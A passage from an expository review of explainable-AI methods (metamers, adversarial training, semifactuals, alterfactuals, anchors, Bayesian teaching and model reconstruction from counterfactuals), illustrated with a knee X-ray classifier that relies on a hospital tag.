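- **Adversarial training.** Here the network learns from images that an attack has altered slightly, with their correct labels. This made metamers more recognizable in all five vision networks tested, while training on random alterations of the same size did not. For the auditory networks, the gain was larger when the attack altered an internal representation of the sound instead of the sound wave.

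Even when networks were adversarially trained, people recognized their late-stage metamers less well than natural images. The benefit of adversarial training does not seem to come from resistance to attack, since across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) found a partial match between the invariances of adversarially trained networks and those of human vision. Twelve people tried to tell metamers from the original photographs without looking straight at them. They almost always succeeded when the metamers came from a standard network. When the metamers came from an adversarially trained network, they did worse the further the images were from the centre of their gaze, falling to near chance at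 the furthest distances. This result applies to peripheral vision, so a doctor looking directly at an X-ray would still see the difference.

### Private blind spots

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to all the other networks of the same modality. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard network, and did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, average recognition by other networks closely tracked recognition by people. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something the task requires every good classifier to ignore.

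*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) tests whether related networks ignore the same differences between images. The researchers used 80 image networks from 15 architectural families to build 1,280 models that predict activity in a person's visual cortex from an image. Each of their 9,000 metamers had to preserve the predictions of every model in one family. On their scale, 0 means a model predicts the same brain response to the metamer as to the original, and −1 means its predictions differ as much as they would for two unrelated photographs. The metamers averaged −0.087 for models in their own family and −0.413 for models in other families.

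The advantage within a family is unsurprising, since the search optimized for it. The second figure is more informative because it shows that the families share some invariances. Metamers lost much of their match in other families but stayed well above −1.

Individual people might also have blind spots that others don't share. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because nobody can read a person's internal responses the way they can read a network's. They doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable in a recognition system, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

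Kamao and colleagues developed a way to search for human metamers without access to the brain. Their program starts from a photograph and changes it in directions taken from an adversarially trained network. A participant briefly sees the original and the altered version, then one of them again, and says which it was. The program uses the answers to adjust the size of the next change until it finds the limit of what the person can detect. People were worse at detecting changes to texture statistics from an early layer of the network than changes to those from a late layer.

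This bears on the third premise, that the viewer notices what matters. A doctor can't learn from a difference between two X-rays if it is too small for her to see, and this method measures how large a difference must be for her to see it. The method does not measure the intended concept, because two knees can look different and both be arthritic.

### The trade-off with robustness

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, which seems to contradict the finding that reducing a model's oversensitivity can make it excessively invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported this effect in classifiers trained to resist small changes. Tramèr and colleagues then compared several such classifiers on handwritten digits. They altered a few pixels, asked 40 people to label the results, and kept the digits that people now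 labeled differently. An ordinary network's output matched the new labels 80% of the time, compared with only 27% to 58% for five networks built to resist various kinds of small changes.

The trade-off arises because the number of pixels that change is a poor measure of whether the digit has changed. Shifting the whole digit slightly alters many pixels but is harmless, while altering a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another. A network that resists only very small changes can still change its prediction after a larger, harmless one. If it also resists larger changes, it will keep its old prediction for some images that now show a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

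Ordinary test data may not reveal the error, because datasets contain features that are both predictive and very hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the standard digit dataset, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

The hospital tag is another such feature. In the two original clinics it is either 0 or 0.5, so a model that splits the X-rays at t = 0.25 keeps the same label under any change smaller than 0.25, while a model that follows the intended rule changes its label when a joint at 0.45 narrows by 0.05. An engineer who trained a model to resist changes of 0.2, in order to make it safer, would therefore push it towards using the tag.

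Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought the digit networks closer to people's labels, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than one with no protection.

Tramèr and colleagues reconcile their result with the benefits of adversarial training. They studied how small input changes affect the final label, whereas metamers match the original at an internal stage and can differ from it as inputs by any amount. One kind of invariance can increase while the other decreases. A network with recognizable metamers may therefore still give the same label after a small but important change, such as a joint that narrows from 0.45 to 0.55.

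### Would such inputs ever occur?

Noise-like metamers are good evidence that a network's late stages have discarded information that people use, but weak evidence that it will misdiagnose anybody, because no clinic will submit an X-ray that looks like static. Labeling static isn't obviously a mistake either, since a classifier has to give every input one of its labels and static has no correct one. The definition that Tramèr and colleagues use excludes such cases by requiring that people be able to give the altered input a new label. Noise-like metamers matter more where somebody might submit strange inputs on purpose, such as unreadable prompts that affect a language model as readable ones do.

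A search can also be steered towards metamers that look less like noise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched the activations of several networks at once, cycling through them ten steps at a time. With a group of convolutional networks (the older standard design for images), the researchers describe even late-stage metamers as recognizable to people, but they ran no experiment to test this. They instead tested about 25 other networks, which classified the late-stage metamers correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of transformers, a newer design, did less well. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking metamers that other networks often misclassified.

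These images show that a metamer need not look like noise, but they don't show that excessive invariance occurs in practice, because people who recognize a metamer of a dog as a dog agree with the network. Matching several networks also hides flaws that only one of them has, which an auditor of that network most needs to see. Suppose a second knee classifier has the score 2n + t − 1. A metamer of (0.8, 0) for both classifiers must keep both n + 2t and 2n + t the same, so n and t can't change and only the exposure can. The doctor would see the same arthritic knee in a brighter image, with no hint of the tag. If the second classifier had the same weights as the first, (0.2, 0.3) would still be a metamer for both. Ensemble metamers are thus better suited to finding flaws that several models share.

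The stronger reply to the objection comes from metamers that look natural but belong to a different class, such as the pictures Jacobsen and colleagues made by swapping ignored numbers. Their method needs an invertible classifier. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) extended the idea to existing networks, using separate invertible networks to recover what the original ignores. In *Show Me What You Don't Know*, Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026) point out that such methods require a new generator for every model studied. They use a pretrained diffusion model instead. At each denoising step, their program estimates the finished image, compares its features with those of the target image, and adjusts the picture to bring the two closer.

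One of their targets was a chest X-ray of a patient with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the heart is on the right. The program used the features of a vision model called Qwen-2B to draw several X-rays with the heart on the left, which the model represented in nearly the same way as the target. Unlike static, X-rays of such patients can turn up in a clinic, and any system that relied on those features alone would have trouble telling them from X-rays of ordinary anatomy.

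The match is never exact, so a later stage might still respond to the small remaining difference. Rousselot and colleagues therefore compare this difference with the one for the most similar real image in the dataset. If the generated image matches better, it can reveal something about the model that the dataset could not.

The generator is less of a problem here than it is for counterfactuals, because an auditor can run any image it produces through the model and measure how well the features match. But the generator's training data still determine which metamers people see. A generator trained on X-rays from many clinics might draw (0.2, 0.3) as a match for (0.8, 0), and the doctor would see a healthy knee with a faint tag beside an arthritic knee without one. A generator trained only on X-rays from the two original clinics would be unlikely to draw that healthy knee, because its training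 data contain no faint tags.

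## Semifactuals and alterfactuals: changes that leave the prediction alone

A metamer may differ from the original in any way that preserves the model's response, so a viewer often can't say what changed. Semifactuals and alterfactuals also preserve the prediction, but they support a more definite claim. A semifactual moves an input towards the decision boundary without crossing it, to show that "even if this were different, the answer would be the same". An alterfactual makes the largest possible change to features the model ignores, to show that "no matter what this is, the answer is the same".

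The table shows three changes to the healthy knee (0.2, 0), which scores −0.8. Its exposure b starts at 0.

| Change | Model's score and prediction | Intended label | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag from 0 to 0.35 | −0.1, healthy | healthy | semifactual |
| Joint from 0.2 to 0.95 | −0.05, healthy | arthritis | semifactual |
| Exposure from 0 to 1 | −0.8, healthy | healthy | alterfactual |

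### Which feature a semifactual moves

The doctor would draw opposite conclusions from the two semifactuals. If she learns that the model would classify the knee as healthy even if the joint were almost completely narrowed, she has found a case of excessive invariance. If she learns that it would classify the knee as healthy even with a faint tag, she will probably be reassured, although a tag only 0.05 more opaque would flip the prediction. The psychologists McCloy and Byrne found in 2002 that "even if" statements make people judge an event to be less of a cause, as Aryal and Keane (2024) recount in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*. Someone defending the classifier could therefore use the tag semifactual to mislead the doctor without saying anything false.

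Researchers disagree about how to choose a semifactual. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest change that keeps the prediction the same. If exposure stays fixed, that means changing the joint, which can move by almost 0.8, rather than the tag, which can move by almost 0.4. This is useful to an auditor because the features that can move furthest have little influence on the score, and some of them should perhaps have more.

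Alfano and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that rejects applicants only if they want both a part-time job and a salary of at least $5,000 a month. Someone who applies for full-time work on site at a lower salary gets the job. She would still get it if she asked to work remotely for a high salary, or remotely and part-time. They write that semifactuals indicate which sets of features are irrelevant, but only the place of work is irrelevant to this model. Salary and hours both matter, since she would be rejected if she asked for a high salary and part-time work.

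They also studied how hard such examples are to compute when every feature is yes or no. For a model that adds up weighted features, a program can work out how far each change would push the score towards the boundary and make the least harmful changes first. The applicant starts with a score of 3, and the model rejects scores below 0. Changing the place of work doesn't affect the score, while changing either the hours or the salary lowers it by 2, so the program can change the place of work and one of the other two, but not all three. Decision trees also allow a fast method. For networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete, which means that under standard assumptions no algorithm is fast in every case. The same results hold for counterfactuals. A program can check any semifactual by running the model once, but for a large network it generally can't prove that no larger change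 would leave the prediction the same.

Aryal and Keane compared eight practical methods on seven tabular datasets. They measured distance from the original, plausibility, the number of features changed, stability, and how easily a semifactual could be confused with the other class. No method was best on most of these measures. The method that did best on average simply picks a real data point of the same class that is far from the original in some feature but shares many others. Half of the methods use a counterfactual as a guide, but this gave them no clear advantage. None of the five measures would score the joint semifactual higher for exposing a flaw.

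A later method, from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), also explains why the prediction holds. In one example, a bank customer could borrow $65,000 instead of $20,000 because he has a fair credit score. The program tracks each feature's contribution to the prediction as the loan grows, and identifies the unchanged feature whose contribution rises most. The doctor would benefit from a similar explanation: the model would classify the knee as healthy even with an almost completely narrowed joint, because there is no tag. But this program could not single out the tag, because an unchanged feature's contribution stays constant in a simple weighted sum.

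In a test with 15 people, participants preferred explanations with a reason in 69% of cases where the loan was granted and 80% of cases where it was refused. The test did not measure whether they understood the model better.

### What a counterfactual about income leaves open

As Wachter and colleagues warned, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores that feature. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. This is true whether the bank's model requires an income of £45,000 for everyone, or £45,000 for women and £35,000 for men.

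Changing her gender in the application tests directly whether it matters, but an unchanged prediction is not enough to show that it doesn't. Both models would also refuse a man with £30,000, although under the second model he would be only £5,000 short, while she is £15,000 short. An alterfactual therefore has to keep both the prediction and the distance to the boundary the same. If it does, it is evidence that the model did not use gender for this applicant, though it may do so for others.

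Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Alterfactual Explanations*. For a model M with decision boundary B, and a distance measure d, they define an alterfactual of x as the altered input a that

maximizes d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

This definition doesn't guarantee that the changed features are irrelevant. It also allows the move from the arthritic knee (0.8, 0) to its metamer (0.2, 0.3), which offsets a change in one relevant feature with a change in another. Looking for the largest change makes this problem worse. If the exposure starts at 0, the furthest input that meets both conditions is (0, 0.4) with an exposure of 1. The doctor would see a badly narrowed joint become healthy and might conclude that the model ignores joints.

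When the features are known, a program can catch the problem by changing them one at a time, but photographs usually don't come with a list of features. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) concede in *Relevant Irrelevance* that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that relevant features stayed the same, but report that it was a good indicator in their experiments.

### Generating alterfactual images

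For those experiments, they built a generator to explain a classifier that tells ankle boots from sneakers. It is a GAN, in which one network draws images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

- **Realism:** the discriminator judges whether the image looks like a real member of a given class. For an alterfactual, this is the class that the classifier assigned to the original.
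- **Prediction:** this loss is small when the classifier's output for the new image matches its output for the original.
- **Similarity:** this loss is the structural similarity of the two images, a measure that roughly tracks how alike they look to people, so training pushes them apart.
- **Relevance:** this loss is |s(x) − s(x̂)|, where x̂ is the new image and s measures distance to an approximate boundary. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, supplies the approximation. It learns to predict the classifier's decisions from the activations of its second-to-last layer.

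To make counterfactuals instead, the researchers reversed the target class, rewarded similarity and dropped the relevance loss.

The alterfactuals kept the classifier's prediction 96.2% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.32, where 1 means identical. They changed features such as a shoe's colour or the width of a boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft.

The relevance loss would not prevent the trade between joint and tag, since both knees are equally far from the boundary. Leaving the loss out can be worse. When Mertes and colleagues did so for greyscale photographs of people wearing face masks, only 48.9% of the images kept their prediction. They still concluded that everything except the mask was irrelevant, because only the mask stayed the same in their example pictures, but this doesn't follow when most of the images changed the prediction.

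### Two studies with opposite results

Both papers tested alterfactuals on people, who saw no explanation, counterfactuals, alterfactuals, or both kinds.

| | 2022 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | invented rules for detecting forged documents | trained network for ankle boots and sneakers |
| Participants | 113 | 131 |
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | no significant difference | better with alterfactuals |
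| Judging which features matter | better with alterfactuals alone | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | no significant difference | no significant difference |

In the 2024 study, participants predicted the classifier's decisions on eight images, half of which it had misclassified. The alterfactual group outperformed the group without explanations by 0.79 standard deviations and the counterfactual group by 0.51. The group that saw both kinds of explanation outperformed the same two groups by 0.97 and 0.69. The advantage of alterfactuals alone over counterfactuals is the least certain result (p = 0.042) and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

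Mertes and colleagues suggest that participants already knew which features distinguish boots from sneakers, since even those without explanations did well on that question. Another possible reason why only prediction improved is that participants saw the explanation while they predicted, and the generator was trained to make each alterfactual look like the class the classifier had chosen. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual may have looked like a boot. Participants could then have predicted the classifier's answer from the picture without understanding its rule. The researchers also had no definitive list of relevant features, so they chose theirs from experience and two other explanation methods.

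The 2022 study avoided that uncertainty by using invented rules. A document counted as forged if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year of creation had no effect. People who saw only alterfactuals judged the relevance of features better than every other group, by 0.82 to 1.24 standard deviations, mainly because they understood the role of parchment colour.

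However, the researchers moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. Judging by their statistics, this left only 45 people in the other three groups, which were now small and no longer randomly assigned. One of their sample alterfactuals also doesn't meet their own definition. It changes a 40-word document from dark parchment to light, and the document is classified as forged either way. But the dark version needs only 51 words to be classified as authentic, while the light one needs 151, so the distance to the boundary has changed.

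Neither study asked participants to find a flaw in a classifier.

### Alterfactual texts

A word has no maximum value, so *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with their opposites. It starts with the words whose deletion least affects the classifier's confidence. It takes each opposite from a database or ChatGPT, and keeps the replacement if the predicted class stays the same, the confidence shifts by at most 5 percentage points, and the text remains similar overall. This produced an alterfactual for 68% to 96% of texts, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the source of opposites.

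Some of the results are odd. In one comment, "makes no sense and is incoherent" became "makes no sense and is coherent", and in another text, a politician's "silly" remark became "mature". These changes hardly affected the classifier's output, but a person still has to judge whether they should have. A classifier meant to detect insults may be excessively invariant if it gives the same answer for "silly" and "mature".

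The method is easier to interpret when it changes only words that shouldn't matter. Nguyen and colleagues swapped gender words such as "she" and "he", and found that the more biased a classifier was by a separate measure, the less often its prediction stayed the same after a swap (a correlation of −0.74). They then asked crowdworkers which of two classifiers was less biased. The 120 people who remained after exclusions did better than chance. But they saw only a sentence giving the percentage of texts whose prediction stayed the same, so the study does not show that seeing the texts themselves would have helped.

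### Anchors and sufficient reasons

An alterfactual is a single altered input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, instead look for a rule that describes a whole region where the prediction holds. For example, a review that contains both "not" and "bad" might almost always get a positive label. A rule A is an anchor for input x if x satisfies it and

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

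where f is the model, z is a randomly altered version of x, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set to 0.95. The probability on the left is the anchor's *precision*. Its *coverage* is the share of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. In its basic form, the program starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest precision, until it is confident that the rule passes the threshold.

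With tabular data, the program keeps the features named in the rule and takes the rest from another row. This works very well on the knee classifier, even with data from only the two original clinics. Suppose each clinic supplied half of the X-rays, and the doctor asks about (0.2, 0):

- If the program keeps the joint and borrows tags, half of the altered knees have a tag at 0.5 and score 0.2. The model calls these arthritic, so the precision is 50%.
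- If it keeps the absence of a tag and borrows joints, every altered knee scores n − 1. The model calls them all healthy unless the joint is completely narrowed, so the precision is practically 100%.

The anchor is therefore "no tag", from which the doctor learns that the absence of a tag is enough for a healthy label. She could not have learned this from a selection of existing X-rays, but the program creates X-rays of healthy knees with tags by combining features of different patients.

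For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the original image and pasted other pictures over the rest. A network still labelled some of the results "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the dog seemed to be underwater or to have a human body. These images are unrealistic, but they show that the network needed much less of the dog than a person might expect. In another test, an anchor for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested included being male and black. The researchers took this as evidence that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

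If an anchor with perfect precision doesn't mention gender, then gender makes no difference anywhere in the anchor's region, which is a much broader claim than one alterfactual can support. But precision is an average and can hide exceptions. If joints and tags were spread evenly, the rule "tag no higher than 0.3" would have a precision of 70% for the healthy label, averaging over a range from 100% for knees without a tag to 40% for those with a tag at 0.3. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes *sufficient rules*, which must meet the threshold at every point of the region. With a threshold of 70%, such a rule could only cover tags up to 0.15.

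In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction had left possible. They prove that anchors with imperfect precision, however high, are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can give any labels to a finite list of inputs and still reach the required precision through its predictions elsewhere in the region. Anchors become informative if their precision is perfect or the tree's depth is limited. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest is also informative, because it guarantees that no closer input changes the prediction.

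Sampling can't establish that precision is perfect. If the prediction stays the same for all 299 random inputs, we can be 95% confident only that the precision is at least 99%. That is good enough for predicting how the model will treat a random X-ray from the region, but less helpful to an auditor looking for a rare failure, because the remaining 1% could include every healthy knee with a tag.

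## How people infer a rule from a few examples

Even if an example is true to the model and isolates what matters, and the doctor notices what it shows, she still has to work out how the model treats X-rays she hasn't seen. The fourth premise is that she can do this, which is hard because any finite set of examples fits many rules.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed before that date. Until then, every green emerald anyone has seen is also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two rules make different predictions about emeralds found later. A grue-like rule for X-rays would depend on the joint in every X-ray the doctor has seen and on the tag in all others.

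Saul Kripke found a related problem in Wittgenstein's later work. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the same results for those numbers and 5 otherwise. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the person settles which rule they meant. The problem is milder for a classifier, since anyone with access can run it on a new input. But a viewer who has only a few examples can't tell which of the rules that fit them the model follows.

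Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to generalize from a few examples to strong common-sense priors, the beliefs about nature and behaviour that people bring to the examples. Some prior beliefs are unavoidable because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, which they also cite, no learning method without prior knowledge beats any other when averaged over all possible distributions of data. However, a network doesn't share people's priors, so it may not have learned the rule that seems most natural to a viewer.

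### A doctor with three candidate rules

Suppose the doctor considers three rules: narrowing only (n ≥ 0.5), tag only (t ≥ 0.5), and the model's own (n + 2t − 1 ≥ 0). She gives them prior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because she would judge by the joint herself. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability that the rule gives to the labels she sees and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each rule fully determines the label, so the probability of a rule that gets any label wrong becomes zero.

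| X-rays shown, with the model's labels | Narrowing only | Tag only | Model's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prototypes: (0.8, 1) arthritis, (0.2, 0) healthy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tag pair: (0.2, 0) healthy, (0.2, 1) arthritis | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint pair: (0.4, 0.25) healthy, (0.6, 0.25) arthritis | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Tag pair and joint pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |

She learns nothing from the prototypes. The tag pair eliminates the rule she thought most likely, and adding the joint pair leaves only the correct rule. If she sees only the joint pair, she becomes more confident in the wrong rule, because that pair eliminates only the tag-only rule.

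A real doctor might not give up her favourite rule so easily. If she thinks any label has a 5% chance of being a glitch, the tag pair lowers her probability for the narrowing rule to 0.17, not zero. If she had started with 0.98 for that rule and 0.01 for each of the others, her probability for it would still be 0.72, and she would probably dismiss the tagged knee as a fluke.

She might also consider a rule that isn't in the table, such as "arthritis if the joint is narrowed or the tag is clear" (n ≥ 0.5 or t ≥ 0.5). This rule fits every X-ray in the table, but it labels the untagged arthritic knee (0.8, 0) as arthritis, whereas the model labels it healthy. A doctor who settled on this rule would expect the model to give false alarms because of the tag, but not to miss cases of arthritis.

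### Choosing examples for a particular learner

*Bayesian teaching* chooses examples by modelling the person who will see them. The probability of showing a set of examples is proportional to

P(the learner reaches the target conclusion, given the examples)

Suppose the teacher wants to convey the model's own rule and can show one set from the table. The values are 0.1 for the prototypes, 0.5 for the tag pair and 0.11 for the joint pair. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these values shows the tag pair about 70% of the time. An engineer who initially gave the tag-only rule a probability of 0.8 would need the joint pair instead.

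Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested the method on 631 people. Participants saw 150 photographs, each with two possible labels such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label an image classifier would choose. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the photographs. Some participants also saw four example photographs, heatmaps, or both.

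| Correct predictions | No explanation | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them, which the researchers call *belief projection*. Someone who always knew the correct label and expected the classifier to give it would predict 100% of its correct answers and 0% of its errors. Participants projected more when they were familiar with the categories. This is a problem for audits by experts, such as doctors assessing knees, because experts know the categories well.

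The heatmaps accounted for the improvement on the classifier's errors, and the examples had no significant effect overall. Helpful examples did better than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong, which is when an auditor needs them. This is possibly because the simulated learner used the same network as the classifier. It would respond to a hospital tag in the examples as the classifier did, while a person might look only at the joint.

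Belief projection also features in a theory of how people interpret heatmaps. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that viewers start from the label they would choose themselves. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each label, and move towards the label with the better match. The weight of the match is

λ · exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

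where λ sets how quickly the weight falls as the two heatmaps diverge. The researchers measured the starting beliefs in a group without explanations, which expected the correct label in 73% of trials although the classifier was right on only 30 of 89 photographs. Other participants marked the regions they considered important. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the answers of people who saw heatmaps. If people interpret examples in the same way, a doctor who sees an arthritic knee with a tag will find the narrowed joint she would have pointed to herself, and will have no reason to change her mind.

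People seem to make similar assumptions about other kinds of AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of a generative AI's choices were closer to people's choices than to the AI's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A doctor who has watched a classifier read clear X-rays well may therefore expect it to do equally well on difficult ones.

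### How many examples fix a rule

The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples that lets a learner rule out every other candidate rule. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with rules that label the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as negative below a threshold and positive at or above it. If the threshold is 9, labelling 8 as negative and 9 as positive is enough to identify the rule, so its teaching dimension is 2.

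A learner who keeps every rule that fits the examples can never identify an exact threshold for a continuous quantity, such as the narrowing of a joint. Infinitely many thresholds lie between the closest healthy and arthritic examples, however many examples the teacher gives, so the teaching dimension is infinite. But many learning programs choose one of the rules that fit. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, so a teacher can convey any flat boundary with two examples, regardless of the number of features.

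This works for the knee classifier with a healthy knee at (0.375, 0) and an arthritic one at (0.625, 0.5). The support vector machine draws its boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. That boundary is n + 2t = 1, the same as the model's. But the two X-rays fit all three of the doctor's rules, so the probabilities she gives those rules stay at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The X-rays could even have come from the two original clinics. A person can therefore learn nothing from two examples that are enough for a program to learn the whole rule, because the two learners make different assumptions about the cases between the examples.

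*Preference-based Teaching* (2017) proves that a teacher can convey any flat boundary through the origin with two examples, in any number of dimensions, if the teacher knows which rules the learner prefers among those that fit the examples. Under another standard model of teaching, the number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions.

### Reconstructing a model from its counterfactuals

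A learner can also draw conclusions from how someone chose an example. Suppose the doctor sees the healthy knee (0.2, 0) change to (0.36, 0.32), where the model predicts arthritis. She might conclude that the model uses only the joint, with a low threshold such as n ≥ 0.3. If she knows that this is the nearest flip by squared distance, she can reject that rule, because it would put the nearest flip at (0.3, 0), with no tag. If she also knows that the boundary is a straight line, she can work out the whole boundary from this one counterfactual. The boundary must be at right angles to the change, so it is n + 2t = 1.

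Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, prove how much depends on knowing how the examples were chosen. A learner looking for a threshold between 0 and 1 can find it exactly with one query if the answer includes the nearest input with the opposite label. If the answer can instead include any input with the opposite label within a chosen distance, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the required precision, as it does without counterfactuals. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that learners often won't know exactly how the examples were chosen.

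Real search methods also miss the nearest point. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactuals that are more accurate when the original input is closer to the boundary. These inexact counterfactuals often still speed up learning. A learner can get more accurate ones by asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, because those queries are closer to the boundary.

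An auditor may only want to know whether a model uses a particular feature. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, show that a single nearest counterfactual is enough to find out for a linear model, because the change is parallel to the model's weights. In the knee example, the change is 0.16 in the joint, 0.32 in the tag and 0 in the exposure, so the model uses the joint and the tag but not the exposure. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature may still matter, and this case is an exception only because the model is linear and the distance is squared. If distance is instead the sum of absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual leaves the joint unchanged even though the model uses it. Yadav and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, anchors can give an auditor no information beyond the predicted labels.

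For curved boundaries, each nearest counterfactual reveals only a small flat piece. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that if the region of favourable predictions is convex and has a smooth boundary, the error of a reconstruction from n counterfactuals shrinks roughly as

n^(−2/(d − 1))

where d is the number of features. With 3 features, halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals. With 11 features it takes 32 times as many, and an image has thousands of features.

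Many systems explain only unfavourable decisions, which makes reconstruction harder even for a linear model. If the knee classifier gave counterfactuals only for X-rays it labelled healthy, a random query would have a 25% chance of returning a counterfactual, since healthy predictions cover a quarter of the plot. Ten random queries would have a 94% chance of returning at least one.

Reconstruction works well on small tables of data. With 400 queries, Dissanayake and Dutta copied neural networks trained on four such datasets, and the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test cases. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an exact method for reconstructing decision trees and groups of trees. Companies may regard this as theft, but it could help outside auditors. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs models from limited data to check whether they treat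 groups fairly, without querying the original during reconstruction.

Realistic counterfactuals sometimes served this purpose as well as the nearest ones. On data about credit applicants, Dissanayake and Dutta's copies agreed with the original model on 96% of test cases, whether they were made using the nearest counterfactuals or the nearest real applicant with a favourable prediction. Agreement fell to 82% with counterfactuals from a generator designed to keep them realistic.

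### Closest and plausible counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo

The best examples for a program may not be the best for people, because people don't fit a boundary to hundreds of counterfactuals. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared closest and plausible counterfactuals in an online game called the Alien Zoo. Players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Players did not know that plant 2 helped only if they also gave one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

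The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a mixture that would have worked better according to a decision tree trained on the game's data. One group saw the closest such mixture, while the other saw only mixtures from the training data, which Kuhl and colleagues counted as plausible. The researchers expected the plausible mixtures to teach better by giving players a more accurate picture of the data.

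Instead, among the 74 people who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, and group had no significant effect over the whole game. Each round multiplies the size of the previous pack, so a small early advantage could have grown into a large final one.

The closest group made better feeding choices but was no better at identifying the rule. When asked which plants mattered, its players classified 2.85 of the five correctly on average, compared with 3.21 for the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The groups did not differ significantly, but only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing. The closest counterfactuals may have taught players what to do next without teaching them why it worked.

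Counterfactuals seem to help. Kuhl and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the game, players who saw closest counterfactuals did better than players who saw none. According to *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), when growth depended on three plants, players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment in which it depended on two.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausible counterfactuals differed more from what players had chosen, which made them harder to learn from. Beginners also did not know which mixtures were normal in an alien zoo, so they could not benefit from realism. A doctor knows what knees look like, so a counterfactual with an impossible joint might confuse her. The game had no intended concept that differed from the model's rule, so it could not test whether either kind of counterfactual exposes a flaw in the model.

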